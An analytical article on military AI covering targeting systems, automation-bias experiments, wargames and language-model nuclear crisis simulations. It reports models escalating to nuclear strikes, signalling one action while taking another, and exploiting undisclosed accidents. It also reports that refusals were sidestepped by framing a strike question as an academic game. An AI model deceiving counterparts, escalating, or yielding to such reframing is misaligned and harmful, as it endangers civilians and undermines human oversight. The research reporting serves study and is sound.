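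AI makes the longer list possible. Bloomberg's Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds. She also said that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. Central Command's Admiral Cooper has stressed that people make the final decision and that AI helps them get through vast quantities of data. But the people making that decision can still have less time to check whether it is right.

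The last row of the table supports the case for more AI. The software flags 54 of the 1,000 entries, and one specialist can check those 54 in 18 hours, with nearly as few wrong strikes as a team of ten. Comparing old and new pictures of 1,000 buildings is tedious work that suits a machine. Palantir's new tools might do this well, but the benefit disappears if staff treat an unflagged target as a verified one, or if commanders respond to the lower error rate by approving five times as many targets.

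The evidence suggests that old data was the main cause at Minab. The fast tempo and the lack of reviewers made it less likely that anyone would notice the data was out of date. Maven's contribution is harder to judge, because the public evidence does not show whether, without it, the staff would have checked more carefully or would still have tried to strike 1,000 targets in a day. If they would have checked more carefully and attempted fewer strikes, then Semafor's sources understate the technology's role when they blame people alone.

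AI explains much more of the error in the case of the ship. The chatbot produced the false claim, and nothing suggests that an old record was to blame. Haste may have contributed, since some intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce and share reports quickly. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools. Hegseth had launched a strategy in January to speed up the military's use of AI, though no published evidence connects it to this analyst's decision.

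Israel's operations in Gaza raise the same questions on a larger scale. +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called the Gospel proposes buildings to attack and another, Lavender, rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Their sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must independently examine each target. Careful examination could catch most of the 3,700 errors, but some of the outlets' sources described approvals that took twenty seconds, which is too little time to do so.

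The unpublished Minab inquiry may contain better evidence about review times than anything available for Gaza. Its investigators examined targeting records and computer logs, which could show how long each person had the Minab file open and whether anyone looked at a recent picture. Hurry was probably a large part of the cause if reviewers had only two minutes, but if they had an hour and never opened a recent picture, more staff and a later deadline might not have saved the school.

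## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

In an experiment, researchers decide when the machine is wrong, so they can count how many of its mistakes people catch. Few experiments have used military participants, and the results of two that appeared in 2026 seem to conflict. In one, future American officers sometimes gave up a right answer because an algorithm contradicted it. In the other, Israeli military personnel trusted software less than they trusted human analysts.

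### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets took the test in May 2025. The members of the public had taken it in 2022, as part of an earlier study of 9,000 adults.

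Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten test pictures with some of the features obscured and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. After most answers, the participant received a second opinion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A message described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the conditions or as still in testing. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

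| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer (share of easier trials with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right (share of the same trials) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Score for AI knowledge, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The two error rates come from the five easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against what they saw. The AI was wrong in about half of these trials, so the cadets' 3.9% error rate means they switched to its answer in about 8% of the trials where it was wrong. The public did so in about 18%. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

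These figures for automation bias count only cases in which a participant switched to the AI's wrong answer. They leave out cases in which the participant had already made the same mistake, so the error also went uncaught. If people were as accurate in the test as in practice, cadets would have started with the wrong answer 23% of the time and switched to it another 8% of the time, so they would have caught about 69% of the AI's mistakes. The public would have caught about 34%. These rough estimates are probably too high because the practice pictures were easier, but they suggest that most of the cadets' advantage came from being better at recognising aircraft. The public's practice scores were barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take the AI's advice.

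Cadets also changed their answers less often in general. The advice was no better than a coin toss, so a participant who ignored all of it would have shown no automation bias. But the cadets were not simply stubborn, since they switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the public switched.

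Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but the 44% figure is hard to interpret. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the cadets' rates are based on 516 trials, which is close to the total of about 524 expected from 236 cadets who each saw five easier pictures, with AI advice on four-ninths of them. The AI should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those trials, so the figure seems to include many in which the cadet was right, the AI agreed and there was nothing to reject. On the same assumption about accuracy, right advice would have contradicted a cadet about 59 times, and the cadet would have accepted it about 29 times, which is much less aversion than 44% of all trials suggests.

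It is unclear how much AI knowledge helped. About 14% of the cadets answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, compared with 0.3% of the 9,000 adults in the earlier study. Cadets were also more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people, although more of them saw benefits in it. Yet once Kahn and colleagues accounted for who was a cadet, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets' training could explain the difference between the groups, but so could the academy's selection of students, their motivation, or the three years between the two surveys, during which chatbots came into wide use.

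The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* goes further than the evidence, because nobody compared trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a task much closer to a real strike decision. It ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a detailed replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

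In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. He found no evidence of automation bias. He also argues that legal scholars have repeated the fear of rubber-stamping so often that it could become conventional wisdom without anyone having tested it.

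The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a computer. It is weaker evidence that they catch a computer's mistakes, because a preference for human sources does not show how many bad recommendations they approve. For example, officers who approved 80% of unjustified strikes proposed by an analyst and 70% of those proposed by software would be showing a preference for the analyst while still approving most of the software's mistakes.

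### How both results can hold

The West Point data also show little sign that people defer more to machines than to humans, since cadets changed their answers about as often on a human analyst's advice as on an AI's. Some of what Kahn and colleagues call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice. If so, the cadets' occasional acceptance of wrong advice doesn't contradict the Israeli personnel's preference for human advice.

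The stakes also differed. In the cadets' scenario, misidentifying an aircraft harmed nobody, while the Israeli participants had to consider civilian casualties. Earlier research on algorithm aversion suggests that people are warier of software when the stakes are higher.

The role of inaction also differed between the two tasks. A person who distrusts targeting software can refuse the strike. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which makes refusal easier. Distrust of a targeting system therefore tends to delay an irreversible act, but a person who distrusts an air-defence system that has correctly labelled an aircraft as friendly could shoot it down.

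Not every experiment finds a bias in either direction. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied software that draws a soldier's attention to objects in a camera feed, and found that it made no detectable difference to people's decisions (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*).

The caution Israeli personnel showed in the experiments is harder to reconcile with testimony from Gaza. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that the officer who described checking targets for about twenty seconds also said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli military disputes such accounts, and Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports of decisions made in seconds. They attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were prepared to accept, citing a later Washington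 Post investigation.

The testimony and the experiments could both be right. A survey participant judges a few cases, with no queue of further targets and no superior waiting for the total. An officer in a war may have orders to accept the system's output unless something looks obviously wrong, and neither experiment tested what people do under such orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause of a mistake is the commanders' decision, not the operator's bias. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system in this way.

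Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The West Point adviser was wrong half the time, and an attentive participant could notice this on the easier pictures. Someone reviewing targets from a system that is right 99 times in 100 has far less reason to be suspicious, so the cadets' 8% may understate how often they would accept a mistake from such a system.

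### Explanations as a remedy

In *Black Box Warfare*, showing people more about how the software reached its recommendation reduced their aversion to it and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between software and human sources. A reader of the paper commented under Schneier's post that the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike.

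Explaining an AI system's recommendations is a remedy for undue distrust, and it helps only if the recommendations are sound. If an explanation raises a commander's approval rate from 60% to 70%, this is an improvement when the extra strikes are justified. But if it raises approval of good and bad recommendations alike, the commander also approves more mistaken strikes. An experiment would need to measure approval of good and bad recommendations separately to tell which happened.

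Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the review, the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently.

An explanation that uses the same data as the recommendation is not an independent check. At Minab, a truthful explanation from software that the main database listed the site as an IRGC facility would have made the mistake more persuasive. The date of the latest satellite picture would have been more useful, because it might have prompted someone to look for a newer one. Another commenter on Schneier's post adds that a reviewer who can see the inputs still can't tell whether the display has left something out. For example, it could miss the 2019 note about the school, which was stored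 in a separate system.

Whether reducing distrust is worth the risk depends on how good the software is. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that, in a test, the best of several AI tools produced tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. The scenario was complicated and of a kind Air Force training does not usually cover, so it may have been especially hard for people. Picking the best of several tools also somewhat overstates how well such tools perform. But if the result holds up, an officer who habitually rejects such a tool's plans will make more mistakes than one who uses them.

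### Experienced players and a rival's unknown AI

Wargames give people more time and a more detailed situation than surveys do. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two crisis games that CSIS researchers ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. Players led Green State, whose ally Orange State had a dispute at sea with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. CSIS invented the countries so that players' opinions about China or Russia would affect the play less.

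The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which CSIS had scripted to worsen the crisis in every round.

In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. More than 60% of each group combined several kinds of response, and nobody relied on military options alone. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how forceful their choices were overall. But players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest options ten times, compared with four times in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to detect weak signals. Players who didn't know about it used medium-strength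 moves more often, to test Purple's capabilities and resolve.

Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to see what Purple was doing, but they worried that Purple's warning software might mistake the extra surveillance for preparations to attack. They decided that the information was worth the risk, and tried to reduce the risk through direct talks.

In the second round, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing as many as 20 Orange soldiers and four of Green's military advisers. Players then chose which part of Purple's military network to hit. Those who knew about Purple's AI leaned towards the systems that process information and support decisions, hoping to slow the crisis down, while those who didn't know preferred to hit weapons. The difference was not statistically significant. Some players feared that cutting Purple's communications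 would leave its software giving advice based on old information, so an attack intended to slow Purple might make it more dangerous.

Purple then attacked much more widely, hitting Green's early-warning radars and satellites as well as bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. This time the two groups' responses differed significantly. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave a way out, while those who didn't chose a stronger conventional attack, reasoning that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". The two groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war.

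CSIS treats the general lack of difference between the groups as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. The game supports that conclusion only weakly, because both groups faced a rival with AI. It compared players who knew about the rival's AI with players who did not. Measuring the effect of AI itself would have required a third group facing a rival without AI. With about 15 players in each group, a standard test would also reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 25% of one group and 75% of the other choosing an option.

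The one significant result is interesting but fragile, because CSIS reports about six comparisons between the groups. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. However, the result fits the strategic theory of crises, in which uncertainty about an opponent makes striking early more attractive, and a larger game could test this directly.

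CSIS also expects leaders to slow a crisis down and leave decisions to humans, and the players in its game did both. But they had time to discuss each move, and Purple waited for their answer, so the game could not show what they would have done with only a few minutes to respond.

### Human players with an AI adviser

The National Security Institute at George Mason University came closer to testing AI advice in a crisis with a December 2023 game about the Taiwan Strait, adapted from a Stanford University design. A human team acted as the US National Security Council. The institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares that team's decisions with recommendations from generative AI. The human players were consistently more proactive, and sometimes aggressive, in trying to influence China's behaviour, while the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive.

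This result shows that people are not always the restraining influence, but it came from a single game, and a different group might have been more cautious. Defensive advice is also not necessarily safer. If China had been preparing an attack that an early show of force could have deterred, the human team's approach might have been better.

In the scenario for a Carnegie Endowment (2024) exercise, an AI adviser joins the National Security Council during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The designers also raised the possibility that Washington would know its adversaries had similar technology, which introduces the uncertainty that CSIS tested.

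Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, has for several years run games on AI and escalation in which participants play countries on both sides. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* reports that the military capabilities in her scenario, set in May 2026, seemed futuristic when she began. She now finds the game "a little bit less like science fiction". She also worked on *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which studied how 107 national security experts handled the risk of escalation in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared their decisions with those of language models playing the same crisis. The group of experts was almost four times the size of the CSIS group, which makes it a better basis for comparison.

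### Short tasks without real consequences

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 45% completed it in return for a bonus of 0.1% of the marks for a course. They received the bonus whether or not their answers about the aircraft were right. An officer on night watch in the fourth month of a deployment is more tired than these cadets were, and probably more bored, but also has much stronger reasons to be careful. It is hard to know which of these differences would affect the officer's decisions more.

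The seven-second limit put some pressure on the cadets' first answer, but they could always reconsider after hearing the AI's advice. The experiment therefore tested whether people use an opportunity to correct a mistake, but did not test what happens as that opportunity shrinks. The other studies have the same gap, since approving a strike on a replica system cannot kill anyone and wargame players can discuss a bad choice afterwards.

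A laboratory experiment could come closer to the choice a warship's captain faces. Participants might earn money for each round and have to fire, stand down or wait for another reading, and their chance of being hit would grow while they waited. Firing would end the round, and hitting a friendly aircraft would cost them most of their earnings. By varying the time limit and the AI's accuracy, researchers could measure how much evidence people demand when they have less time, and compare it with the optimal thresholds under decision theory.

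The West Point design also missed one of the two main kinds of automation bias. It measured errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, but could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Participants who received no advice moved on to the next picture and could not correct their first answer. Officials described an error of omission at Minab. To test for such errors, researchers could give people a long list of targets, have the software flag only some of the bad entries, and count how many of the remaining bad entries people find.

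Participants also know that someone is studying them. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether this made the Israeli personnel more careful, since their caution contrasts sharply with the reports from Gaza. Anonymous answers would reduce this effect but might not remove it, because officers know what a responsible answer looks like.

Emotion is even harder to reproduce. The commenter who described the paper's source data also reports that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A survey can record such feelings, but an officer who has just lost friends in an attack may feel them much more strongly, and may make less effort to find a reason to reject a target the software proposes.

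## Simulated crises in which language models decide

Language models can play out a crisis in minutes, so researchers can run far more games with them than with people. Two early studies appeared in 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model at a time played all eight countries in a 14-turn simulation, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly. In a scenario with no initial conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, or about one per game. *Human vs. Machine* compared models' choices with those of experts, whose number grew from 107 to 214. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the more advanced GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine.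 Telling the models that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two rival nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army.

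On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, signaled an intended action, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides chose simultaneously, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a value, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

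The table shows the share of each model's games that reached each level. A game that reached a high level also counts at the levels below it.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as moving weapons forward | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

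Taking both players together, Payne counts tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic strikes in 76%. All-out war occurred three times. Press reports blurred these levels. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* stated that the models "launched nuclear strikes" in 95% of scenarios. It also reported that GPT-5.2 escalated to all-out war in 14% of games, without mentioning that GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level both times and a simulated accident had raised it. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. (Some of Payne's own footnotes state that GPT-5.2 chose it, so the confusion is not entirely the journalists' fault.)

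Even the 95% figure can include threats as well as nuclear strikes. The "tactical use" category covers every option from a single tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher options are threats against cities. A player who went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions only three such threats before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold, so the overcount is probably small.

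No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. The mildest action they took, in about 7% of cases, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the scoring helps to explain it. Whichever side took the harsher action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. A threat against cities counted as a much milder threat until someone had used a nuclear weapon. An all-out attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn. The models could see how the territory changed after each turn, so they had evidence that conceding would lose ground to a harsher opponent.

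### Games with and without a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory then won. The win counts in this table exclude games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
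|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Claude's win rate fell from 100% in open-ended games to 33% in games with a deadline, but its own actions hardly changed. The drop was largely due to a change in GPT-5.2, which lost every open-ended game against a rival but won 75% of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical-use level in one of six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference and each game were independent, a split this lopsided would occur about three times in 1,000.

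In one game, two sides competed for mineral deposits, all of which would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind when the last turn began. It wrote in its reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. Decision theory predicts part of this change, since on the last turn there is no later choice to keep open. Whether a nuclear strike is then worth it depends on how bad the strike is compared with losing the deposits, and the game imposed very little penalty for it.

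GPT-5.2's opponents often failed to predict the change. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and interpreted an earlier unfulfilled threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it announced, but GPT-5.2 then launched a nuclear attack. Both forecasts relied on how GPT-5.2 had behaved when more turns remained.

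Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so their effect is hard to isolate. In one scenario, the player read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, the player read about the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, but also that a country facing annihilation had to consider every option. Either text could have encouraged nuclear use even without a deadline. The competition for minerals is better evidence because its scenario did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still reached the tactical-use level in both of its games there against other models, but two games are a very small sample.

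These deadlines also differ from the ones a warship's captain faces. The game limited the number of turns but didn't limit the time for each decision, so a model could reason as fully on the last turn as on the first. Payne's result is therefore about having no later chance to act, and it doesn't show what happens when a player has too little time to examine the evidence.

The first-strike scenario comes closer to the problem of incomplete information. Each player received a warning that the other was preparing a massive nuclear attack, although neither had yet chosen an action. The warnings were in effect false alarms, and they set up Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In one game, Claude wrote on the first turn that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. It pulled its forces back to their starting positions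 and eventually won. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4. By then GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, so Gemini had more evidence of a threat than the original warning.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

When a player chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps harsher. The player learned of the change, but the opponent saw only the harsher action. Such accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

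The players could have used their next public statement to explain that an escalation was unintended, and their instructions prompted them to consider it. None ever told the opponent this, and some tried to exploit the accident instead. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure territory it had gained.

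The rules gave each side reasons not to disclose an accident. A harsher action gained more territory, so an accident could help the side that had it. An explanation would also have been hard to believe, since the opponent couldn't check it. In Payne's game an accidental nuclear strike looked exactly like a deliberate one, whereas when an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, Pakistani officers could at least see that it carried no warhead and that no others followed.

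The opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. That may be too harsh, because at nuclear levels Claude's actions went beyond its signals 60–70% of the time, far more often than accidents alone could explain. A player who assumed that Claude meant to escalate would usually have been right. But the assumption is dangerous in the few cases where it is wrong, and a country's accidents are harder to recognise the more often it bluffs or deceives.

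A fairer test would let a player back up its explanation, for example by giving up the territory it had gained through the accident. Researchers could then see whether the models offered to do this and whether their opponents believed them.

Both accidental all-out wars began with GPT-5.2 choosing an option near the top of the scale. In one, it chose tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". These were three steps below all-out war, and the accident added all three. In the other, it chose a final warning, just one step below. If accidents happen 10% of the time and are equally likely to add one, two or three steps, the tactical strikes carry about a 3% risk of all-out war and the final warning carries a 10% risk. A player who wants to avoid all-out war should therefore stay well below it on the scale and avoid even the final warning, although it is only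 a threat.

### Asking the same question five times

Payne's 21 games were too few to measure how often a model would make the same choice in the same position. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured this by using short multiple-choice questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate. The researchers varied which country had to decide, added sentences to some versions, and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

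In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

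GPT-5.2's results in the two studies differ partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, if the turns were independent. GPT-5.2 reached Payne's tactical-use level in 64% of games, so the scenarios, the scoring or the growing pressure of a long crisis probably explain much of the remaining difference.

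The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Shuffling the options between runs may have contributed, but the models showed only a slight preference for any position on the list.

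An officer who asked such a model once would not know whether the answer was typical. Asking five times would reveal the instability but would also let the officer pick the answer that suited an existing plan. Agreement between the five answers would not be an independent check either. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

The country being advised affected the answers more than the added wording did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early use to deter a conventional attack. They also read a smaller set of answers closely, and a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.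 An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, found the models more willing to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. It covered every kind of escalation, not only nuclear use, so both results can be right, but neither supports a simple rule about which countries get aggressive advice.

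In some prompts, the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It made no significant difference for the other five models.

Language can also affect what models recommend. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same crisis in different languages, and Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Two allies using the same software in their own languages might therefore receive different advice about the same crisis.

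### Changing the instructions

If small changes in wording can make a model more aggressive, other small changes should be able to make it calmer. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this by rerunning Rivera and colleagues' simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800.

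| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against the risk of unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction eliminated nuclear attacks. A short summary of research on escalation had much less effect, cutting the average score by about 8%. The model seems to have responded better to a task than to background reading. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

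The reductions are large, and anyone who can edit a prompt could try the same thing. But they come from ten runs of each version with one small model, and every version still escalated during the 14 days. The simulation also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, which is a serious gap because a country that gave in to every demand would score very well. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player and lost every time. A useful test would record both how much a calmer model escalated and what it lost.

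Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, so it works as a safeguard only if that answer is a good one. For Mistral, the extreme actions were apparently among the less likely answers.

### Models, training text or rules

Researchers disagree about what causes the escalation. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point to the text models learn from. They argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private. Rivera and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the literature's focus on escalation might bias the models.

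*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, reports that every model became more escalatory. It attributes this partly to training text, arguing that bad prompts or random noise could not fully explain it. However, the game itself may also have moved the models in the same direction, since they all played the same one.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the escalation comes from the rules of the simulation. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and let them describe their own moves instead of picking from a menu. When the players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version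 only a few times, and acknowledge they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

Game instructions can push players towards force. In the strategy game *Age of LLM* (2026), the prompt's first sentence listed two ways to win, one nuclear and one military, and presented peace only as a way to force a draw. Its designers concede that this steered the models towards active victory. Touchent's crisis was similar in that a nuclear launch eliminated the opponent and ended the game.

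Different models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules do not fully explain their behaviour. In Payne's scenario about a test of alliance leadership, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities within 16 turns. Training text is not a full explanation either. Rivera and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks, whereas the finished GPT-4 never chose one. The two versions had presumably learned from much the same text, so the later training seems to account for most of the difference.

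Payne thinks this kind of training also explains GPT-5.2's restraint, and that it sets a high threshold for escalation, which the model can cross when it faces a deadline. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If he is right, a safety test without a deadline would miss the conditions in which the model is most dangerous.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that could settle part of the argument. It would run one fixed version of one model in one scenario, varying only whether the players are assigned goals and whether they choose from a menu. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. If escalation largely disappeared when players set their own goals, many of the earlier results would reflect the design of the games more than the models. Isolating the effect of the training text would also require comparing models before and after their safety training.

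### From simulated choices to real forces

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about the models and very little about how people would conduct a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson reply that the models are still worth studying, because future decisions may come from people and AI working together. A government that consults a model needs to know whether the model's advice changes with the country, the language or the number of turns left. Simulations can measure this, but they cannot show what an armed force would do with the advice.

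Armed forces are also more likely to use a model as an adviser than as the decision-maker. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz do not count Russia, probably because they define a commitment differently. A model that only advises can still influence the result. If it often lists a nuclear threat among its options, officials may start to treat such threats as normal, although they could also dismiss the suggestion at once. None of these simulations included a person who could respond in either way.

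The way researchers phrase a question may also produce answers that a model would not give in use. Touchent found that several of the nine models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. The game is therefore a poor guide to what a model would tell an official who asked directly. The finding also suggests that an official could get around the refusal by calling the crisis an exercise.

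A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened in the game. Payne based his two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so some of his models' reasoning may come from books about the Cold War. In a real crisis with new weapons and leaders, a model would have less to copy and might behave better or worse.

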